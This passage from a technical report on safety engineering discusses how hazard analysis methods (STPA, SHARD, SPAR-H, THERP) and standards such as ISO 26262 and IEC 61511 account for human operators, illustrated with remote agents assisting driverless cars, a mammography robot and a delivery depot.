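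A concurrent task analysis then lists what the person and the system must each do to reach a good outcome. According to UCLA's *Concurrent Task Analysis for Autonomous Systems Safety*, the analysis identifies where each can fail, which tasks connect them, and how a failure spreads from one to the other. In the Austin case, the agent has to open the request, identify the bus, check its signals and answer, while the car has to keep watching the bus. If the software stopped updating its reading of the bus while it waited for the answer, neither it nor the agent would notice the stop arms coming out after the car had sent its pictures. Listing both sets of tasks side by side makes that gap easier to spot.

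Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, describe the person and the machine as two loops. Each one observes, orients itself, decides and acts, possibly at a very different speed from the other. Their method, published in December 2025, has five steps:

1. Draw the activities of the person and the system side by side.
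2. Mark each point where one passes something to the other, which the other then observes.
3. Apply a general list of failures to each of these points.
4. Rewrite the failures to suit the particular system.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

For the third step, Larwood and colleagues provide sets of questions they call lenses. One lens compares how people use the system with how its designer intended them to use it. Another concerns the machine's output, including how accurate it is, whether it conveys uncertainty, and whether a small change in the input can drastically change the output.

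They illustrate the method with an imaginary airport where software suggests how to fit an extra aircraft into the landing order. The idea came from a real incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency. In the example, the controller may not understand the software's suggestion in time. If this keeps happening, the controller may start ignoring the software or accepting its suggestions without understanding them. More training in trusting the software could reduce the first response but encourage the second, while clearer suggestions would help with both.

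The example mainly covers information passing from the machine to the person. In Austin the error passed from the person to the machine, but the same questions apply. An agent who can only answer "Yes" or "No" cannot express uncertainty, so a "Can't tell" button would give the software better information. Larwood and colleagues have not shown that teams using their method find more problems, and they offer no fixed procedure for tracing failures.

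### A mammography robot and remotely controlled ships

Published applications give a better idea of how much these methods produce. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses a two-armed robot that supports patients who cannot hold the position needed for a breast X-ray. Staff cannot hold these patients themselves because of the radiation. The robot must hold someone who may be frightened or in pain, and who would encounter it only about once every three years.

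Radiographers, engineers and patient representatives first helped map the procedure, from starting the robot to releasing the patient. The team then applied SHARD, a variant of HAZOP with five guidewords: omission, commission, early, late and value. "Commission" means that something happens when it should not, and "value" means that information or a physical output is wrong. The team listed 77 deviations and rated 33 as high hazards. For example, if the X-ray is taken too early, while the patient is still moving, the patient may need another dose of radiation.

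The team used STPA only to look for human mistakes. They found 35 unsafe actions by radiographers or patients, such as a radiographer approving the robot's planned movement without checking the safety margins, or a patient failing to report pain. They also found seven common errors that could occur at any stage, including trusting the automation too much. Many of the hazards came from reasonable actions taken at the wrong moment rather than from broken parts.

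As a result, Stefanakos and colleagues tightened all 19 of their original requirements and added eight. One new requirement prevents a single action by one user from starting a movement or an X-ray. A similar rule might have kept the car in Austin from moving after one person's "No". But the team analysed a planned procedure, not a robot in clinical use, and rated the hazards by judgement. It has not yet tested whether the new requirements prevent the errors.

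In *Towards safe human–machine interaction in remotely controlled ships* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied ships with a small crew on board and a control centre on shore. Their STPA diagram contained 10 control actions and 14 kinds of feedback. With help from five experts, they identified 27 unsafe control actions and 42 factors that could cause them. Of the unsafe control actions, 13 involved the operator and 14 involved the ship's own systems.

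They also combined STPA with a standard classification of human error, because they thought STPA alone explained too little about why people make mistakes. For each unsafe action, an analyst looks for causes in the operator's condition and surroundings, then in supervision, and finally in the organisation. If an operator orders a turn too late to avoid a collision, for example, the analyst might find that a cluttered screen overloaded the operator, that simulator training was inadequate, and that the company put output ahead of managing fatigue.

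This helps stop an analysis from ending at "operator error". But Zhang and colleagues studied a general type of ship, not one company's control centre, so the organisational causes are hypotheses that a company would have to check against its own rosters, training records and screens. Hasbullah and Theotokatos acknowledge a similar weakness in their ship analysis, which relied on secondary data and may have missed complications of real operations. A company could check directly for one danger they identified, an interface that prevents the operator from overriding the ship's software.

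### What the methods miss, and what they cost

The number of problems an analysis finds is weak evidence of how complete it is. Hawkins describes a project in which analysts applied both HAZOP and STPA to a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. For HAZOP, they checked 168 combinations of seven guidewords and 24 functions, and found 113 hazardous malfunctions. STPA produced more than 1,000 possible causes of unsafe control actions. These totals are not a direct measure of relative thoroughness, because one malfunction can have many causes.

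The longer list does take more work. A team that spent 15 minutes on each of 1,000 causes would need 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. Teams with less time may do better to analyse a few critical exchanges thoroughly than to rush through the whole system.

The mammography project allows a closer comparison, because Stefanakos and colleagues recorded which method led to each change. Of the 27 new or tightened requirements, 13 came from SHARD alone, seven from STPA alone and seven from both. The team concluded that either method alone would probably have missed some hazards. The figures support this, but they make the methods look more different than they are, because the team did SHARD first and then deliberately left technical faults out of its STPA, which left less chance for overlap.

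Neither comparison shows how many hazards both methods missed. A developer could estimate this by having two teams analyse the same system separately. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards. If it has also found about half of all the hazards, there are about 60 in total. The teams have found 50 between them, so about 10 remain.

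This estimate is probably too low. Some hazards are obvious to everyone and others are hard for anyone to see, so the lists overlap more than they would by chance. Two teams that start from the same incomplete diagram will also miss the same things. Having each team draw its own diagram, and including a remote agent in at least one of the diagrams, would help.

Developers can also check their lists against experience. Hawkins and colleagues recommend comparing the situations engineers have described with data from systems in use. Developers can check their list of hazards in the same way after every incident or near-miss. If the list already included a wrong answer about a school bus, for example, they should find out why the safeguard failed or why nobody added one. If it did not, they should look for the exchange or belief they left out, and for other places where they made the same omission.

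The mistaken "No" is much easier to pick out now than it would have been before January 2026. A team working in advance might have listed hundreds of equally believable deviations, from a mislabelled picture to an agent pressing the wrong button. To decide which ones justified a second check, the team would have needed to know how often agents get such questions wrong.

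## How much of a safety requirement can rest on a person?

Engineers start with a safety requirement for the whole system and split it among the parts, some of which may be people. If a developer knows how often remote agents misread a school bus, it can work out how good the rest of the system has to be.

### Giving a person a share

Hawkins and colleagues want engineers to start with a requirement on behaviour visible from outside, before setting requirements for parts such as the brakes. For example, a car must stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to react if that vehicle brakes suddenly. Engineers then work down through the design in tiers. In one example, the first tier divides a driverless car into sensing, control and actuation, and the next divides sensing into cameras, laser scanners and satellite positioning. At each tier, engineers write requirements for the smaller parts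 and explain why meeting them would satisfy the requirement above.

That example contains only hardware and software, but a person can also be one of the parts. The person's share of the safety requirement needs to specify a task, a time limit, the information the task depends on, and a success rate.

Suppose an infusion pump suggests a dose and leaves the nurse to set it, and the patient's blood pressure must not stay below the doctor's range for more than three minutes. The sensor and software need 15 seconds to detect the fall and sound an alarm, the pump needs 15 seconds to change the flow, and the drug needs a minute to work, which leaves the nurse 90 seconds. The nurse's part of the requirement might then be to reach the bed and set the suggested rate within 90 seconds of the alarm, at least 99 times in 100, given a display showing the patient's name, pressure and suggested rate.

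Writing this down may show that the person's share of the requirement is unrealistic. If nurses on the ward often take two minutes, the hospital can't simply replace them with faster ones. Hawkins and colleagues describe the same problem with bought-in sensors. When a sensor can't meet its requirement, engineers have to change the rest of the design and divide the requirement again. On the ward, the alarm could sound earlier, or the pump could make the first small change itself.

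Other parts of the system may also need requirements that protect the nurse's ability to meet their share of the safety requirement. Hawkins and colleagues suggest requiring that the alarms on an insulin pump in intensive care not unnecessarily distract nurses from their other tasks. A pump that sounds ten needless alarms an hour takes up time that nurses may need to keep another patient safe.

### Controllability on the road

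Car engineers also count on people to help avoid harm, though less visibly. Under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, they rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs, and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. This last rating, called controllability, covers the driver, passengers, pedestrians and other drivers.

| Class | Meaning | Share of people expected to avoid harm |
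|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically everyone |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

The three ratings together determine how rigorously engineers must develop the part that could fail. The scale runs from QM, which requires only ordinary quality management, through levels A, B and C to D, the strictest. For a potentially fatal hazard in everyday driving, C3 leads to level D, C2 to level C, and C1 to level B. Overestimating people's ability to control a hazard can therefore lower the standard for the software by two levels. Boeing made a similar mistake when it assumed that pilots would respond to a 737 MAX fault within four seconds.

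Supporting the better classes takes many test participants. A common test puts 20 people through the hazard. If all 20 avoid harm, engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that at least 86 per cent of people would. At the same confidence level, they would need 29 successes out of 29 to support C2 and 299 out of 299 to support C1, so in practice many ratings must rest on judgement.

### A delivery depot classified in 2026

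*Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, March 2026) shows how the classification can leave people out. It analyses a depot where a central computer moves delivery vans between washing, charging and loading bays. Sensors track vans and workers, and each van also has its own obstacle detection and emergency braking. The paper identifies eight hazards, all of which end with a van hitting a pedestrian, and derives six safety goals rated from QM to C.

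All six goals are assigned to the vans or the depot's equipment rather than to people, although an operator can stop any van from a control screen and workers can press emergency buttons. The goal for emergency stops requires the mechanism to be available at all times. The depot can meet that goal even if nobody notices a van and presses the button in time.

The design details support this cautious choice. Each button works only on vans within 10 metres of it, but Pandey and colleagues define high speed partly by a stopping distance of more than 10 metres. A worker standing at the button could therefore press it as soon as a fast van came within range and still be hit.

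People matter more in how the analysis rates its goals. Pandey and colleagues rate each goal twice at high speed, once for a depot that keeps people out of the vans' area and once for a depot that lets them walk anywhere. Letting people in raises the ratings of five of the six goals by two levels and the sixth by one. The lower ratings therefore depend on workers staying behind the barriers, so a large share of the safety argument rests on people who are given no requirement.

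Pandey and colleagues' treatment of controllability is also questionable. They rate obstacle detection and braking at only level B in the most dangerous scenario, because a van's automatic emergency braking provides "a degree of controllability". This uses a safeguard to justify building the same safeguard less rigorously. The emergency braking needs both a signal from the obstacle detection and working brakes, so it cannot help when either fails.

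The study also contains an arithmetic error. Each van must stop if it loses contact with the central computer for more than 3 seconds, because it supposedly covers 10 metres in that time at 15 miles an hour. The correct distance is about 20 metres, twice the assumed range of the van's sensors. A limit of 1.5 seconds would match the study's reasoning.

### Credit for answering an alarm

Refineries and chemical plants use a simpler rule. Their engineers count independent layers of protection and credit each one with the factor by which it reduces the frequency of an accident. Under the industry's safety standard, IEC 61511, an operator's response to an alarm from the ordinary control system normally gets a credit of no more than 10, so engineers assume that the response fails at least 1 time in 10. That rate includes failures of the sensor and the alarm as well as the operator.

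Suppose a tank would overflow once in 10 years if nobody intervened, and the company will accept only one overflow in 10,000 years. An operator with a good alarm, a written procedure and enough time reduces the frequency to once in 100 years. The remaining factor of 100 has to come from something else, such as a separate automatic valve. A second alarm would not provide it, because the same operator would have to answer both.

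Companies can claim a lower failure rate for an operator's response if the alarm equipment meets the stricter standards for safety systems, but industry guidance advises against claiming a rate below 1 in 100. *Three laws good*, by Cook, Simpson and colleagues, reports the same limit for ships and aircraft, where engineers assume that a person doing an urgent, safety-critical task will fail at least 1 time in 100.

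Cook and colleagues, of the defence company BAE Systems, object to how designers use this figure. Designers can claim much more credit for software than for a person, so they put their effort into the software. Testing software for every combination of broken equipment is expensive, so they also leave the hardest situations to the operator, as Bainbridge had warned.

They illustrate the result with a system that spends 90 per cent of its time on simple work, with a 1 per cent failure rate, and 10 per cent on difficult work, with a 10 per cent failure rate. The simple work contributes 0.9 percentage points to the overall failure rate and the difficult work 1 point. Even software that did all the simple work perfectly would only cut the overall rate from 1.9 to 1 per cent. That improvement would disappear if operators lost so much practice that their failure rate on the difficult work rose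 to 19 per cent.

A cap of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 is crude because it is the same for well-designed and badly designed tasks. But it stops developers from claiming that an operator will hardly ever fail, and they can apply it without a psychological model.

### Estimating an error probability

Nuclear engineers use human reliability analysis to estimate how often people will fail at a particular task. Idaho National Laboratory developed one widely used method, SPAR-H, for the American nuclear regulator. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) divides the analysis into five steps.

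The analyst first decides whether the task involves diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis here means any mental work, from interpreting confusing readings to deciding to act. Diagnosis starts with an error probability of 1 in 100, and a simple action such as pressing a button starts with 1 in 1,000. Most tasks involve both, so the analyst has to justify leaving either out.

Next, the analyst rates eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, training, procedures, equipment design, fitness for duty and the way the organisation works. Each rating has a multiplier. The analyst multiplies the starting probability by all eight multipliers, then adds the results for diagnosis and action.

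Applied to a remote agent who has to read a school bus's signals, the method might work like this. If the agent's screen is poor, SPAR-H multiplies the diagnosis error by 10, which raises it from 1 to 10 per cent. Pressing the wrong button adds 0.1 points. If the agent also has barely enough time, another multiplier of 10 raises the diagnosis error to 100 per cent. SPAR-H has a correction for such cases, in which N is the starting probability and M is the product of the multipliers:

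error probability = (N × M) / (N × (M − 1) + 1)

With N at 0.01 and M at 100, the answer is about 50 per cent.

The choice between 10 and 50 per cent depends on whether the analyst judges the poor picture and the shortage of time to be separate influences. Whaley and colleagues warn analysts not to count one influence twice. If the agent is short of time only because the poor picture takes longer to read, the analyst should penalise the picture or the time, but not both. If a company rule also cuts the agent off after a few seconds, both penalties may be fair.

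The analyst compares the time available with the time the task requires, including time to gather information and consult colleagues. If the task involves both diagnosis and action, the analyst first reserves enough time for the action and gives the rest to diagnosis. For example, if an officer has 60 seconds to avoid a rock and the ship needs 45 seconds to turn after the order, the officer has 15 seconds to work out what is happening.

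The fourth step adjusts for links between one error and another. The last step sets a minimum error probability, because very small estimates are not believable. Whaley and colleagues note that a man in his forties has about a one in a million chance of dying from a heart attack in any given hour. An analyst who estimates that an operator will fail only once in a million attempts has therefore ignored the chance that the operator will die at the controls. They suggest never going below 1 in 100,000 for a single failure, and expect most estimates for operators dealing with an accident to fall between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000. Three Mile Island showed that operators can fail even when they have plenty of time.

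SPAR-H was built around reactor control rooms, so its multipliers may not suit a remote centre for driverless cars. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, in which its staff model a human action using five functions: detection, understanding, decision-making, carrying out the action, and coordination between teams. Coordination would matter for an agent who has to work with a roadside crew, but this method also comes from nuclear plants.

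### One dangerous answer per million miles

An estimated error rate becomes useful when a developer combines it with figures for the rest of the system. The following figures are invented, and nobody outside the companies could replace them all with real ones, because the companies do not disclose how often their cars request help.

Suppose a driverless car sends one request every 100 miles, 1 per cent of the requests are dangerous if the agent answers wrongly, and agents answer 1 per cent of requests wrongly. Multiplying these three rates gives one dangerous wrong answer per million miles. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would get about four such answers a week.

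Adding a software check that misses 10 per cent of wrong answers would let only one dangerous answer through every 10 million miles, or one every two and a half weeks for the fleet, if its misses were unrelated to the agents' mistakes. But if the check uses the same pictures as the agent, it will tend to fail when the agent does.

Analysts call this dependence. The best-known way to estimate it comes from THERP, a method that Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out for the American nuclear regulator in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. The analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence and uses that level's equation to find how likely the second failure is once the first has happened. In the table, N is the check's ordinary miss rate of 10 per cent.

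| Dependence | Equation | Miss rate after a wrong answer | One dangerous answer gets through every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 10 million miles |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 14.5% | 6.9 million miles |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 23% | 4.4 million miles |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 55% | 1.8 million miles |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 million miles |

Under moderate dependence, the fleet would have nearly one dangerous answer a week instead of one every two and a half weeks. The equation also implies that even if the check's ordinary miss rate were zero, it would still miss 1 in 7 of the agents' errors, or about 14 per cent. A developer who needed no more than one dangerous answer per 10 million miles could not reach that target just by lowering the ordinary miss rate. The developer would have to reduce the agents' errors or make the check more independent, for example by giving it a sensor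 that the agent does not use.

These figures come from an equation made for human tasks, so they illustrate the effect but do not predict it. Even within nuclear engineering, analysts have used the equations beyond their original purpose. Whaley and colleagues say that the equations were used in THERP for small linked tasks, such as pressing buttons and turning switches, and that using them uncritically for larger failures is "not appropriate". They think larger human failures depend on each other mainly when a mistaken understanding persists from one to the next, and that new information can break the link. A misleading picture can link software's errors to the agent's in a similar way, although software has no such mindset.

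THERP's equations can also conflict with the laws of probability. In *Human Failure Event Dependence*, Herberger and Boring (2016) give the example of two events with probabilities of 70 per cent and 4 per cent. Even if the second event happens only when the first does, it can follow the first no more than 4 times in 70, or 5.7 per cent of the time, but THERP's equation for complete dependence would put this at 100 per cent. There is no conflict if the 4 per cent describes only cases where the first event has had no influence, so analysts need to specify which probability they mean. Herberger and Boring also point out that THERP leaves out negative dependence, in which one error makes the next less likely. For example, an operator who has just failed to start one pump may take more care with the second.

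The regulator's newer model is meant to represent the mechanism of dependence by identifying how the first failure changes the circumstances of later actions, according to the NRC. A developer of driverless cars can measure dependence more directly by collecting pictures that agents have misread and running the software check on them. If the check misses 5 of 20 wrong answers, the developer can estimate its miss rate after a wrong answer at about 25 per cent, without having to choose a level of dependence.

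The example also applies the same 1 per cent error rate to every request. This assumption could matter more than dependence, because the dangerous requests may be the hardest to answer. If agents get 10 per cent of those wrong and nearly all the others right, their overall error rate could still be about 1 per cent or lower. Without the software check, there would then be a dangerous answer every 100,000 miles, ten times as often as with a uniform 1 per cent error rate.

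### How well the estimates match real crews

Researchers have tested human reliability methods by having several teams of analysts assess the same tasks. In a European exercise in the 1980s, organised from the research centre at Ispra in Italy, 15 teams studied one nuclear plant. Their estimates for a single task could differ by more than a factor of ten, even when they used the same method.

The later International HRA Empirical Study also compared predictions with what operators did. At a simulator in Halden, Norway, 14 crews of licensed operators responded to a ruptured steam generator tube, both in an ordinary version and in one where other faults hid the symptoms. Some crews also responded to a loss of feedwater. About a dozen analysis teams had predicted which actions would cause trouble and how often crews would fail.

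The estimates for a single action again often differed by a factor of ten or more. They tended to be higher for the actions that crews found harder, so the methods had some predictive value, but the match was uneven. Several teams were too optimistic about the most difficult actions, which matter most in a safety case. In an American follow-up, more than one team applied the same method, and their results still differed. Much of the difference arose before any calculation, from how well each team understood the situation the crew would face.

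Simulator studies cannot settle whether low estimates of failure rates are right. If none of 14 crews fails at an action, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A study of 14 crews therefore cannot distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000.

Regulators have long known that the choice of method is a problem. NRC researchers and Sandia National Laboratories compared several methods with a published list of good practices, which tests how an analyst works, not whether the answer is right. In November 2006, the Commission directed its advisory committee to help find a single model for the agency, or guidance on when to use each one. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra published the response, *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)*, in 2021, more than 14 years later.

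### Numbers, and Leveson's objection

An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten can still be good enough for a decision. If agents' true error rate is between 0.1 and 10 per cent, the unchecked system in the example has one dangerous answer every 100,000 to 10 million miles. Even at the lowest error rate, it would fail a requirement of at most one per 100 million miles. But the estimate would not show whether the system met a requirement of at most one per million miles, so the developer would need better data or a larger margin.

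A developer who relies on an agent without estimating its error rate is still assuming that the rate is low enough. Stating an estimate lets a reviewer see that assumption and dispute it. It can also help the developer decide what to improve, since halving the number of requests reduces the danger as much as halving the agent's error rate and may be easier.

Leveson, who developed STPA, has a more basic objection. According to Cook and colleagues, she argues that engineers have either ignored people in hazard analysis or treated them as if they failed at random, like hardware. Human errors are more systematic, because they depend on the situation and on what shapes people's behaviour in it. Another competent crew facing the misleading panel at Three Mile Island might well have made the same mistake, so a failure rate averaged over ordinary days would have been irrelevant.

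She also argues that reliability and safety are different properties, since reliable parts can still interact dangerously. A remote agent who answers 99.9 per cent of questions correctly can still cause an accident if a question is ambiguous, and the ambiguity may not show up in the error rate until an unusual scene occurs.

Defenders of human reliability analysis can reply that its multipliers represent the situation. SPAR-H, for example, greatly increases the estimated probability of error when a display is misleading. But the analyst has to know that the display is misleading before applying the multiplier. Leveson's objection is strongest here, because the calculation cannot include a harmful interaction that nobody has found. Engineers should therefore search for harmful interactions first, remove those they can, and quantify what remains.

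The objection is weaker for frequent, similar tasks. A company that has recorded 100,000 answers about blocked lanes knows a good deal about how often its agents get them wrong, whatever the causes. That error rate will stay useful as long as the screens, workload and streets change little. It is much less useful for predicting errors during a blackout or at a new kind of emergency scene.

### Human performance as an assumption to monitor

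Developers can also treat a person's success rate as an assumption that might be false. They could then validate it and record it in the safety case, as Hawkins and colleagues require for physical assumptions. For instance, a safe following distance depends on how hard each car can brake and how slippery the road is, so engineers must validate and record those figures.

A useful assumption includes the conditions under which it should hold. For example, a company might assume that remote agents handling up to 40 requests an hour on the current screen will answer within 10 seconds and wrongly report a school bus's signals as off no more than 1 time in 100. If the company redesigns the screen or raises the workload, it has to test the assumption again.

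The first test should use the people who will do the job, working at the pace the job requires. To support a claim that their error rate is at most 1 per cent, the company would again need 299 successes out of 299. For 0.1 per cent, it would need almost 3,000 successes without a failure. The questions should include plenty of dangerous scenes with poor light, partly hidden signals and impatient drivers. Many different agents should answer them, because the results of a single very careful agent would reveal little about the rest.

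Once the system is in use, the company needs measures that would expose a false assumption before somebody is hurt. The table lists measures for the examples in this section.

| Assumption | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Agents rarely misread a school bus's signals | Errors on test questions with known answers, counted separately for school buses |
| Agents answer within 10 seconds | The share of later answers in the busiest hour of each week |
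| The software check catches most wrong answers | The share of known wrong answers that it accepts |
| Few requests are dangerous if answered wrongly | The share that reviewers judge dangerous in a random sample |
| Nurses respond to a pump's alarm within 90 seconds | The time from alarm to first action, and the number of alarms per nurse |
| Workers stay out of the depot's van area | Entries that gates and sensors detect |

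Averages can hide the problem in most of these rows. The average answer time can be five seconds even if some waits last ten minutes during a blackout. Reviewers should also sample cases where the agent and the software agreed, because a company that examines only disagreements will miss every case where both made the same mistake.

The company has to choose in advance how bad a result must be before it acts. Suppose it mixes 1,000 test questions into its agents' work each month and expects 10 errors. If it investigates whenever it finds 18 or more, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once every six years. If the true error rate doubles, the company has about a 70 per cent chance of noticing within a month. A lower threshold would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

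Agents could also change their behaviour to suit the measure. An agent who answered "Yes" to every question about a bus's signals would never send a car past a loading bus, but would leave cars waiting behind parked buses. The company therefore has to count needless waits as well as dangerous answers.

Hawkins and colleagues recommend software that monitors trends in a system's behaviour, because a gradual decline can give early warning of danger. But their manual covers safety work only until the system enters service, so a developer needs a separate plan for what follows. That plan should link each monitored trend to a response. If agents start answering late, for example, cars could stop accepting remote answers about school buses and wait until their own sensors confirm that the bus has switched off its signals. If workers keep entering the depot's van area, the vans could slow down enough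 to stop for anyone they detect.
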